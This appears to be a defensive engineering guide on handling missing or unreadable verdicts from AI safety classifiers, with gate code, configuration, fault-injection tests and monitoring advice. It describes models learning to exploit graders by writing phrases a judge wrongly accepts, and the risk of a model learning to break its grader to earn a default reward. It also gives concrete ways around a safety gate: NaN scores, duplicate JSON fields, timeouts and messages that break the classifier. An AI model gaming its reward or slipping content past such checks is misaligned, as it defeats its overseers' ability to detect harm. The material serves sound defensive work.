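Inspect applies a different rule if the unreadable reply comes from the model under test. It counts an answer in the wrong format as incorrect and keeps it in the denominator. This can change a score a lot. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment, MiniMax-M3 produced readable JSON in 34% of 872 replies, and each unreadable reply got zero for its verdict. A later search of the text found exactly one verdict in every reply, and 70% of those verdicts were correct.

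When testing a guard model, researchers can score an unreadable reply by what the gate would do with it. If they don't know which gate will use the model, they can publish error rates for both failing open and failing closed.

### Filtering a dataset

Developers who filter training data can keep a document with an unreadable verdict, drop it, or hold it for another check. No published study seems to measure how this choice affects a dataset, so the following figures are invented, reusing the earlier example of a million messages but treating each message as a document. Of the 1,990 unreadable replies, 1,000 concern violations, and readable verdicts miss another 450 violations. The example assumes that the classifier never wrongly blocks a document and that human reviewers make no mistakes.

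| Unreadable documents | Violations left in the dataset | Contamination | Permitted documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1,450 | 0.146% | 0 |
| Drop | 450 | 0.045% | 990 |
| Hold for human review | 450 | 0.045% | 0, after reviewing 1,990 documents |

Dropping documents with no verdict removes more than two thirds of the contamination and loses only 0.1% of the permitted documents, which seems a good trade for a general training set. But 0.1% is the overall rate, and the loss may be concentrated in one kind of text. If the dataset contains 5,000 permitted documents in Greek, and 700 of the 990 lost documents are among them, dropping removes 14% of the permitted Greek documents.

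Dropping documents with missing verdicts is a poor choice if the developers are collecting violating text to train a better classifier. The new classifier would not be trained on the documents that its predecessor couldn't handle, and it might fail on them too. People should label those documents first.

Holding documents is easier than holding chat messages because no user is waiting. Developers can run the classifier again the next day or try a slower one. They need to store "no verdict" as a separate label so they know which documents to recheck.

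### How a default becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. If the program can't read the grader's reply, it may assign a default score. Some responses will happen to cause unreadable replies. If the default is higher than the score other responses usually earn, training will make responses that cause unreadable replies more common, even if they are harmful.

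GRPO, a common training method, compares the rewards of a group of responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a dangerous request. Two are safe and earn 1, five are harmful and earn 0, and the last is harmful but gets an unreadable reply from the grader. The last response's advantage depends on the default:

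| Default for the unreadable reply | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 0, as for a harmful response | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | +0.41 |
| 1, as for a safe response | +1.21 |
| Leave the response out | none |

Whether a reward of 0.5 is neutral depends on the rest of the group. Here it is above the group's average of 0.31, so training reinforces the harmful response. If six of the other seven responses had been safe, the average would have been 0.81, and training would have discouraged the response.

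Leaving a response without a verdict out of training avoids rewarding it. But training then discourages only the harmful responses that get a verdict, so those that prevent one could make up a growing share of the harmful responses that remain.

### Evidence from graders that give wrong verdicts

There seems to be no documented case of a model learning to make its grader's reply unreadable, so the danger is hypothetical for now. But models do learn to exploit wrong verdicts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the judge accepted phrases such as "Thought process:" as correct answers, and the model ended up writing these phrases instead of solving the problems.

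Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a model will exploit first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Beforehand, they planted 14 kinds of empty answer in the model's fine-tuning data, because it rarely produced them by itself. For each kind, they calculated its exposure, the expected number of rewarded answers per training step:

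exposure = N × p × a

Here N is the number of responses per step (256 in this study), p is the share of responses that are of a given kind, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. In 12 of the main runs, the model exploited a flaw, and each time it began with the kind of response that had the highest exposure. No kind with an exposure below 1.92 became established in those runs.

The experiment that came closest to testing a bad default for missing verdicts used a judge built to accept every answer that lacked the required box. The model was exploiting this judge by step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. Missing formatting earned the reward here, but it was missing from the model's answer, not from the judge's reply.

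The formula can be adapted to a default of 1 by making *a* the chance that a response breaks the grader. If 2% of responses are of a kind that breaks it half the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56. That is above 1.92, so a model might learn to write such responses, though the 1.92 comes from one small model and isn't a general limit. Without planted answers, that model wrote only 5 responses of the empty kinds in 76,800 and never exploited the judge, so a model may not discover a rare fault in a grader during a short run.

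Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the model earned few rewards for real solutions, so each fake solution that was accepted had about 2.6 times as much influence as on easy problems. The equivalent in safety training would be requests that the model usually answers harmfully, as in the group of eight.

### Choosing a reward for a missing verdict

Even when a judge always returns a probability, developers still have to decide how to reward uncertain cases. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained models with Jev, the commercial classifier that returns only probabilities. When the reward was 1 minus the probability of harm, responses that Jev confidently passed but a separate guard model judged harmful became rarer in all 11 runs. When the reward was 1 for any probability below 50% and 0 otherwise, such responses became more common in both runs that used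 this rule. The second rule gives the full reward to a response with a 49% probability of harm, much as a default of 1 would give it to an unreadable reply.

The study also tried sending uncertain responses to a second judge, much like holding a document for another check. This can't help when the first judge is confident and wrong. The second judge missed all ten of the confidently passed responses that people had labelled harmful. A missing verdict is easier to handle because the program can detect it and always send the response to a second judge.

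If the second judge fails too, assigning the lowest reward is usually the cautious default, because the model gains nothing by breaking the grader. But this can punish good behaviour when the grader declines to judge a sensitive exchange. Of the 34 responses that Dahir's judge declined to classify, 14 were refusals of harmful requests, and a reward of 0 would have discouraged them. Leaving such responses out is reasonable if they are rare and the grader's output clearly shows that it declined.

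Developers may also reuse an evaluation's default in training without reconsidering it. OpenAI, for example, lets them use its graders for both evaluations and fine-tuning. A program that records a harm score of 0 whenever it can't parse the grader's reply makes the model look somewhat safer in an evaluation than it is. If the same program supplies a training reward that is highest when the harm score is 0, the model gets the full reward every time its output causes the grader to give an unreadable reply.

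## How can a pipeline be built and tested so that a missing verdict is noticed?

A missing verdict goes unnoticed when some part of the program turns it into an ordinary verdict, or when the check never runs. A gate that treats "no verdict" as a separate result fixes the first problem. The second needs tests and counts from outside the gate, because a gate that never runs can't report anything.

Official guidance supports the general principles. SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that security mechanisms should "deny requests unless the request is found to be well-formed" and consistent with the policy, and that failed components should deny access. OWASP gives similar advice. According to Secure Code Warrior, OWASP's current Top Ten also counts failing to identify a problem as a weakness, along with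 failing to prevent it and responding badly to it.

NIST wrote its controls for information systems in general, and many have blanks for each organization to fill in, such as the state a system should enter after a given failure. Applying them to a safety classifier requires engineering judgement. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many missed violations any of these practices prevents.

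### A gate with three results

This gate reads JSON with a field called `verdict`:

```python
def read_verdict(check, item):
    try:
        reply = check.classify(item, time_limit=check.time_limit)
        label = read_json(reply)["verdict"]
    except TimeLimitError: return NoVerdict("timeout")
    except FormatError:    return NoVerdict("malformed")
    except Exception:      return NoVerdict("other_error")
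    if label == "safe":    return Allowed()
    if label == "unsafe":  return Violating()
    return NoVerdict("unknown_label")

def gate(check, item):
    result = read_verdict(check, item)
    record(check, item, result)
    if result == Allowed():   return PASS
    if result == Violating(): return STOP
    return check.no_verdict_policy(result.reason)
```

The first function returns one of three results, and the second turns that result into an action. Each check also has an entry in a configuration file. For a check on an agent's outgoing e-mail, it might be:

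```yaml
check: outgoing_email
classifier: guard-model-2026-08-14
schema: verdict-3
time_limit_ms: 800
no_verdict_policy:
  timeout: hold
  other_error: hold
  malformed: stop
  unknown_label: stop
```

"Hold" leaves the e-mail in the drafts folder until the classifier returns a verdict or a person reads it. This policy is stricter with malformed replies than with timeouts because a malformed reply is more likely to concern a violation. Another check could have a different policy, depending on the costs of a missed violation and a false block. Four replies show how the gate works:

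| Reply | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| `{"verdict": "safe"}` | allowed | pass |
| `{"verdict": "controversial"}` | no verdict: `unknown_label` | stop |
| `{"verdict": "sa` | no verdict: `malformed` | stop |
| nothing within 800 milliseconds | no verdict: `timeout` | hold |

The second reply is valid JSON, so `read_json` returns the label, but the label matches neither expected value. On the third reply, `read_json` raises an error before the program has a label to compare. A keyword search for "unsafe" would have treated both replies as safe.

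No variable in this code starts as "allowed", so an error can't leave an old permission in place. The last exception handler catches every kind of error, which MITRE lists as a weakness in the same category as failing open. That is acceptable here because the handler can only return `NoVerdict`, and the two more specific handlers before it preserve the reason for the most common failures. MITRE also lists detecting an error without acting on it, as when a gate logs a failed check and then shows the content anyway.

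The code around the gate should release content only after it receives `PASS`. For example, if `record` fails because the disk is full, the gate raises an error and returns nothing, so the e-mail must not go out.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a design for keeping confidential data out of the prompts that programmers send to coding agents, blocks the prompt after any failure, whether a timeout, an unreadable reply, a service error or an unrecognized decision. The paper's justification is that leaked data can't be recovered, while a false block merely inconveniences a developer. That is reasonable for confidential data, but a program that recorded only `BLOCK` in all these cases would make an outage indistinguishable from real violations. The program should therefore record the reason with the result. Mend's library, for example, can keep the original exception in the result of a failed check.

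### Where to write the default

The default should be a required setting in the check's own configuration entry, with no fallback value, and the program should refuse to start if it is missing. Otherwise an upgrade can reverse the check's behavior, as happened in the AISIX gateway with configuration files that had left the setting out. The same release handled another change more safely. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, the gateway removed a setting called `mandatory` and now rejects any configuration that still contains it, so the operator has to choose again.

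Lower layers shouldn't set their own defaults for a missing verdict. If a parser returns `harmful` for a reply it can't read, or a library marks the content as valid, that default decides the outcome before the configured policy applies. Lower layers should report that there is no verdict and let the gate apply the policy.

Two NIST controls fit this arrangement. Under one, an organization lists its failure conditions with a procedure for each, and under the other, it names the state a component should fail into. The four lines under `no_verdict_policy` are a small version of the first control's list. NIST's procedures include alerting the operator and giving instructions for the next step, which may be to do nothing.

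The program should also check at startup that every name in the configuration refers to something real. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study that audits AI agents for damage over repeated runs, describes a near miss. If a typo had given a test the name of a nonexistent server, the study's software would have silently dropped the test, and a failed run could then have counted as a pass. A survey of all 76 tests found no such error, but the software now checks for it. The survey gives no evidence that the new check has caught anything, but a check this simple to add needs little evidence.

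### Closed lists and pinned versions

A classifier's reply is an input to the gate, and NIST recommends checking inputs for syntax, length, numerical range and acceptable values. For labels, this means comparing the whole value with a short list of allowed labels. The program can ignore capitalization and surrounding spaces, but it shouldn't infer a label from a value that still doesn't match.

Scores need the same treatment. This code looks harmless:

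```python
if score > 0.5:
    return STOP
return PASS
```

If the score is `NaN` ("not a number"), a gate that blocks only scores above 0.5 lets the content pass, because `NaN` is not greater than any number. Python's standard JSON parser accepts `NaN` by default, so the value can reach the gate. A safer gate passes content only if the score is at least 0 and at most 0.5, and treats any score that is not between 0 and 1 inclusive as a missing verdict. If the score comes from label probabilities, the gate also has to check that they add up to nearly 1.

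Fields can also contradict each other. A reply with the verdict `safe` and the category `S1` (violent crimes) passes a schema that checks each field separately. The reply doesn't show which field is wrong, so the gate should count it as malformed.

None of these checks detects a change in what a valid value means. Suppose a field called `result` used to be true for violating content, and a new release makes it true for permitted content. Every reply still has the right fields and types. The schema can help catch this by including a fixed version name, such as `verdict-3`, which the parser compares with the one it expects. This works only if developers change the name whenever the meaning changes, so testing is still needed.

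The classifier, its prompt, the schema, the list of labels and the thresholds depend on each other, so developers should pin their versions together and rerun the tests when any one changes. NIST asks developers to control and document changes in this way, and lists regression testing, which repeats old tests after a change, among its options. Recording the versions with each verdict helps an operator trace a sudden rise in malformed replies to a particular release.

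A pinned classifier may miss attacks that a newer version would catch. Before relying on the new version, an operator can try it on real traffic. AISIX has a monitor mode for this, which lets content through but records what the guardrail would have done. If the check couldn't run, the record includes a reason such as `custom_timeout`, so the operator can count missing verdicts as well as blocks.

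### Time limits that fit inside each other

Several programs may be waiting for the same verdict, each with its own time limit. The innermost limit should expire first, so that the program with the right policy makes the decision. In Copilot Studio, for example, an agent goes ahead by default if the threat detection service hasn't answered within a second. A company that runs its own service could give its classifier 800 milliseconds and have the service return "block" if no verdict arrives in that time. The remaining 200 milliseconds have to cover the network and everything else the service does. The agent's default would then apply only if the whole service were down or the network were slow.

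A retry has to fit within the same limit. With 800 milliseconds in total, the e-mail check could make two attempts of 400 milliseconds each. The second attempt helps if the slow reply was a momentary fault. But if the classifier often needs 500 milliseconds for a long message, both short attempts will fail where one long attempt would have succeeded. An operator should choose the limit from measured response times, including those for the longest inputs.

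Time limits can be generous when nobody is waiting for the result. *PolicyGuard* allows 10 seconds by default before it blocks a prompt. The database checks in *No Task Fails Every Time* have 30 seconds to finish, and any that take longer count as failures.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes a stricter response to connection errors in an agent that adjusts a simulated chemical plant every five minutes. If the connection to the agent's language model fails or times out, the software stops the control loop and marks the cycle as failed in the audit log, without retrying or switching to a fallback model. This makes failures easy to notice in an experiment, but a public chatbot that shut down at the first timeout would annoy its users. For a chatbot, it is better to retry briefly and count a failure if the retry also fails.

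### Keeping the raw reply

A recorded reason of `malformed` doesn't show whether the classifier answered the user, refused, or ran out of tokens. Somebody has to read the reply to find out, so the gate should save the raw text whenever it has no verdict, along with the versions and the reason the model stopped. It should also save a small random sample of the replies it could parse, because a parser that misreads a verdict doesn't mark anything as missing.

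Saving malformed replies creates a privacy risk, because a classifier may quote the message it is judging. NIST advises organizations to limit the personal information they process, minimize its use in testing, and dispose of information after a set period. The store of malformed replies may be small, but it could hold some of the most sensitive text in the system, because many of the replies could concern violating messages or contain answers to harmful requests. Few people should have access to them, and the program should delete them after days or weeks. When developers turn a real malformed reply into a test case, they can usually replace the user's words and keep only the faulty format.

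A short reason code can stay in the ordinary logs much longer. AISIX takes its failure tags from a fixed vocabulary and limits them to 64 characters, so they contain none of the screened text. Records from older versions of the gateway can still include text supplied by an operator's scripts, some of it derived from users' requests or from secrets. Upgrading doesn't remove that text.

Developers also have to decide how much of the reason to reveal to the user. NIST recommends giving senders no feedback when a message fails a format check, because adversaries could learn from it. If a public chatbot announced that its classifier had returned an unreadable reply, an attacker would know that the message was worth refining. Using the same stock refusal for violations and missing verdicts avoids this, but honest users can't tell which one occurred. For a company's own agent, as in Claude Code,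 the benefit of knowing whether a retry makes sense probably outweighs that risk. AISIX gives the calling application a separate code, `guardrail_unavailable`, which the application can log while showing the user a vaguer message.

### Known violations on the live path

The most direct way to test a check is to send it something it should stop. NIST asks organizations to verify their security functions at times such as startup or at regular intervals, and to alert someone when verification fails. For a safety classifier, a program can send known samples every few minutes along the same path as real traffic. Calling the classifier directly isn't enough, because that bypasses the gate, the routing and the configuration, where many failures occur.

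A violating sample needs a harmless partner. If the classifier is down and the gate fails closed, the gate stops the violating sample and the test seems to succeed. The two results together are much more informative:

| Violating sample | Harmless sample | Likely condition |
|---|---|---|
| stopped as violating | passes | working |
| stopped, no verdict | stopped, no verdict | classifier or parser is failing, and the gate fails closed |
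| passes | passes | the gate fails open, never runs or only monitors |
| passes | stopped as violating | the program reverses the verdict |

Pairing the samples in this way is engineering judgement, not official advice. For the e-mail check, the violating sample could be a message that blind-copies an outside address the company owns, so that nothing leaks if it is sent. The classifier should have caught this sample reliably in earlier runs, because otherwise an ordinary classification error will set off the alarm. The gate must treat the samples exactly like real traffic, but the program that counts real traffic should leave them out.

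Every route needs its own pair of test samples. In AISIX, a guardrail on `openai/*` covers every model reached through that entry. If an operator later adds a separate entry for `openai/gpt-4o`, requests for that model no longer go through the guardrail, but a test that uses any other model will still pass. AISIX also runs no guardrails on its file upload and download routes, and the usage records don't show that the check is missing. Uploading a file that contains a violating sample would reveal this.

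Samples can find a partial failure too, if the operator sends enough of them. One violating sample every five minutes makes 288 a day. If 2% of requests skip the check at random, the chance that at least one sample gets through that day is

1 − 0.98²⁸⁸ ≈ 99.7%

If only 0.1% of requests skip it, the chance falls to about 25%. If the failure depends on the message, for example because the classifier can't handle Greek, English samples won't trigger it no matter how often the program sends them.

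### Breaking the classifier on purpose

Some failures are too rare to wait for, so developers have to cause them. This is called fault injection. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) includes a catalogue of faults for testing agents' tools, which a developer could adapt to a classifier. The faults include timeouts, temporary errors, rate limits and corrupt replies, such as invalid JSON or text that has been cut short. Two profiles set how often each occurs:

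| Fault | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3% | 10% |
| Temporary error | 5% | 15% |
| Rate limit | 1% | 5% |
| Corrupt output | 2% | 8% |
| Partial write | 1% | 5% |

If the faults were independent, about 11% of calls would have at least one fault under the mild profile and 36% under the harsh one. The profiles are test settings, not estimates of how often real services fail. The software chooses the faults with a fixed random seed and logs each one, so after fixing a bug, a developer can repeat the same sequence of faults.

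A developer can also generate malformed replies from the schema. Start with a valid one:

```json
{"verdict": "safe", "category": "none"}
```

Cutting off a complete 39-character reply after each of its first 38 characters gives 38 incomplete replies, none of which should pass. Other tests remove a field, replace the label with an unknown word, change `"safe"` to `["safe"]`, or add a sentence in front. In a matching control, NIST asks organizations to verify that a system behaves predictably when it receives invalid input.

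One variation could defeat the gate described above:

```json
{"verdict": "unsafe", "verdict": "safe"}
```

Many JSON parsers, including Python's, silently keep the last value when a field appears twice. If that value is `safe`, the gate passes the content, so `read_json` has to reject repeated fields. Constrained decoding normally prevents them, but the test takes little effort and still protects the gate if somebody later turns the constraint off.

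Tests often replace the real classifier with a fake one that returns a fixed answer. If the fake reached the live system by mistake, it could return `safe` for everything. The software in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* prevents this by making it impossible to create the fake model outside a test.

A complete test covers the alert as well as the gate. These are the results a developer might require for the e-mail check:

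| Fault | Expected gate action | Expected alert |
|---|---|---|
| Label outside the list | stop | at the first one, because the classifier or schema has probably changed |
| Reply cut short | stop | when malformed replies exceed their usual range for any kind of traffic |
| Reply takes longer than 800 milliseconds | hold | when timeouts exceed their usual range |
| Classifier unreachable | hold | within a minute |
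| Classifier name misspelled | none, because the startup test fails | failed deployment |
| Check detached from a route | none, so the e-mail goes out | the violating sample passes |
| Check left in monitor mode | none, so the e-mail goes out | the violating sample passes |
| Labels reversed | passes violations, stops harmless e-mail | both samples give the wrong result |

In the last three rows, even a well-written gate can't protect anyone, because it either doesn't decide or receives a reversed verdict. The alert is the only defence in those cases, so developers should confirm that it reaches a person and not just a log.

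### Counting what the gate does

An operator needs separate counts of "allowed" verdicts, "violating" verdicts, malformed replies, timeouts, other errors, and items that passed without a verdict. The last count matters most under a policy that fails open, because it measures how much unchecked content users received.

A single count of blocked items can hide an outage. Suppose a gate normally blocks 100 messages an hour for violations. If it instead blocks 60 for violations and 40 because of timeouts, the hourly total is still 100. AISIX labels both kinds of block as `blocked`, and its documentation advises operators to filter by a second label, `error_type`, to distinguish an outage from a policy decision.

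The results should also add up:

requests = allowed + violating + no verdict

If the application handled 50,000 requests that needed a check and the gate recorded 48,700 results, then 1,300 requests never reached the gate or left no record. The request count has to come from the application, because the gate can't count requests it never received. *No Task Fails Every Time* applies a similar rule to its audits. Its software now requires exactly the planned number of runs and raises an error if the list of runs is empty. Previously, it would have given an empty list a label that counted as clean.

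AISIX records only the first reason when a request bypasses two guardrails, so its usage records can be used to count affected requests but not every failure. A request can also bypass an input check and then have its answer blocked. Someone who looked only at blocked requests would miss that the model provider had already received an unchecked prompt.

The block rate can reveal a failure that produces no errors. At 10,000 messages an hour and a normal block rate of 1%, with only random variation, the number of blocks would stay between about 70 and 130 in nearly every hour, so an hour with none is a clear sign of trouble. A small route with 200 messages an hour expects only two blocks and will have none in about 13% of hours. For that route, it makes more sense to compare whole days, each with an expected 48 blocks. Real traffic also varies with the time of day and the news, so the expected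 range should come from several weeks of the operator's own data.

For a given classifier and code, the expected block rate depends almost entirely on what people send, so a benchmark can't supply the expected range. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *WildGuard* reports a false-positive rate of 78.9% on OR-Bench, compared with 1.2% on XSTest.

Averages have the same problem with malformed replies. In this invented example, the overall rate looks reassuring:

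| Language | Messages | Malformed replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 950,000 | 760 | 0.08% |
| Greek | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |
| Other | 40,000 | 40 | 0.1% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

An alert set at 1% of all traffic would never go off, even though the classifier fails on nearly one in eight Greek messages. An operator should break the counts down by route, message length, classifier version and customer, as well as by language. Very small groups produce false alarms, so an alert might require both at least 20 malformed replies and an unusual rate.

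An alert on malformed replies per account works better without a minimum rate. If one account causes 15 malformed replies in an hour, averages barely change, but the user may be searching for a message that reliably breaks the classifier. A person should look at those replies the same day. Neither NIST nor OWASP suggests a number for such an alert, and an operator will have to adjust it after seeing how often ordinary users trigger it.
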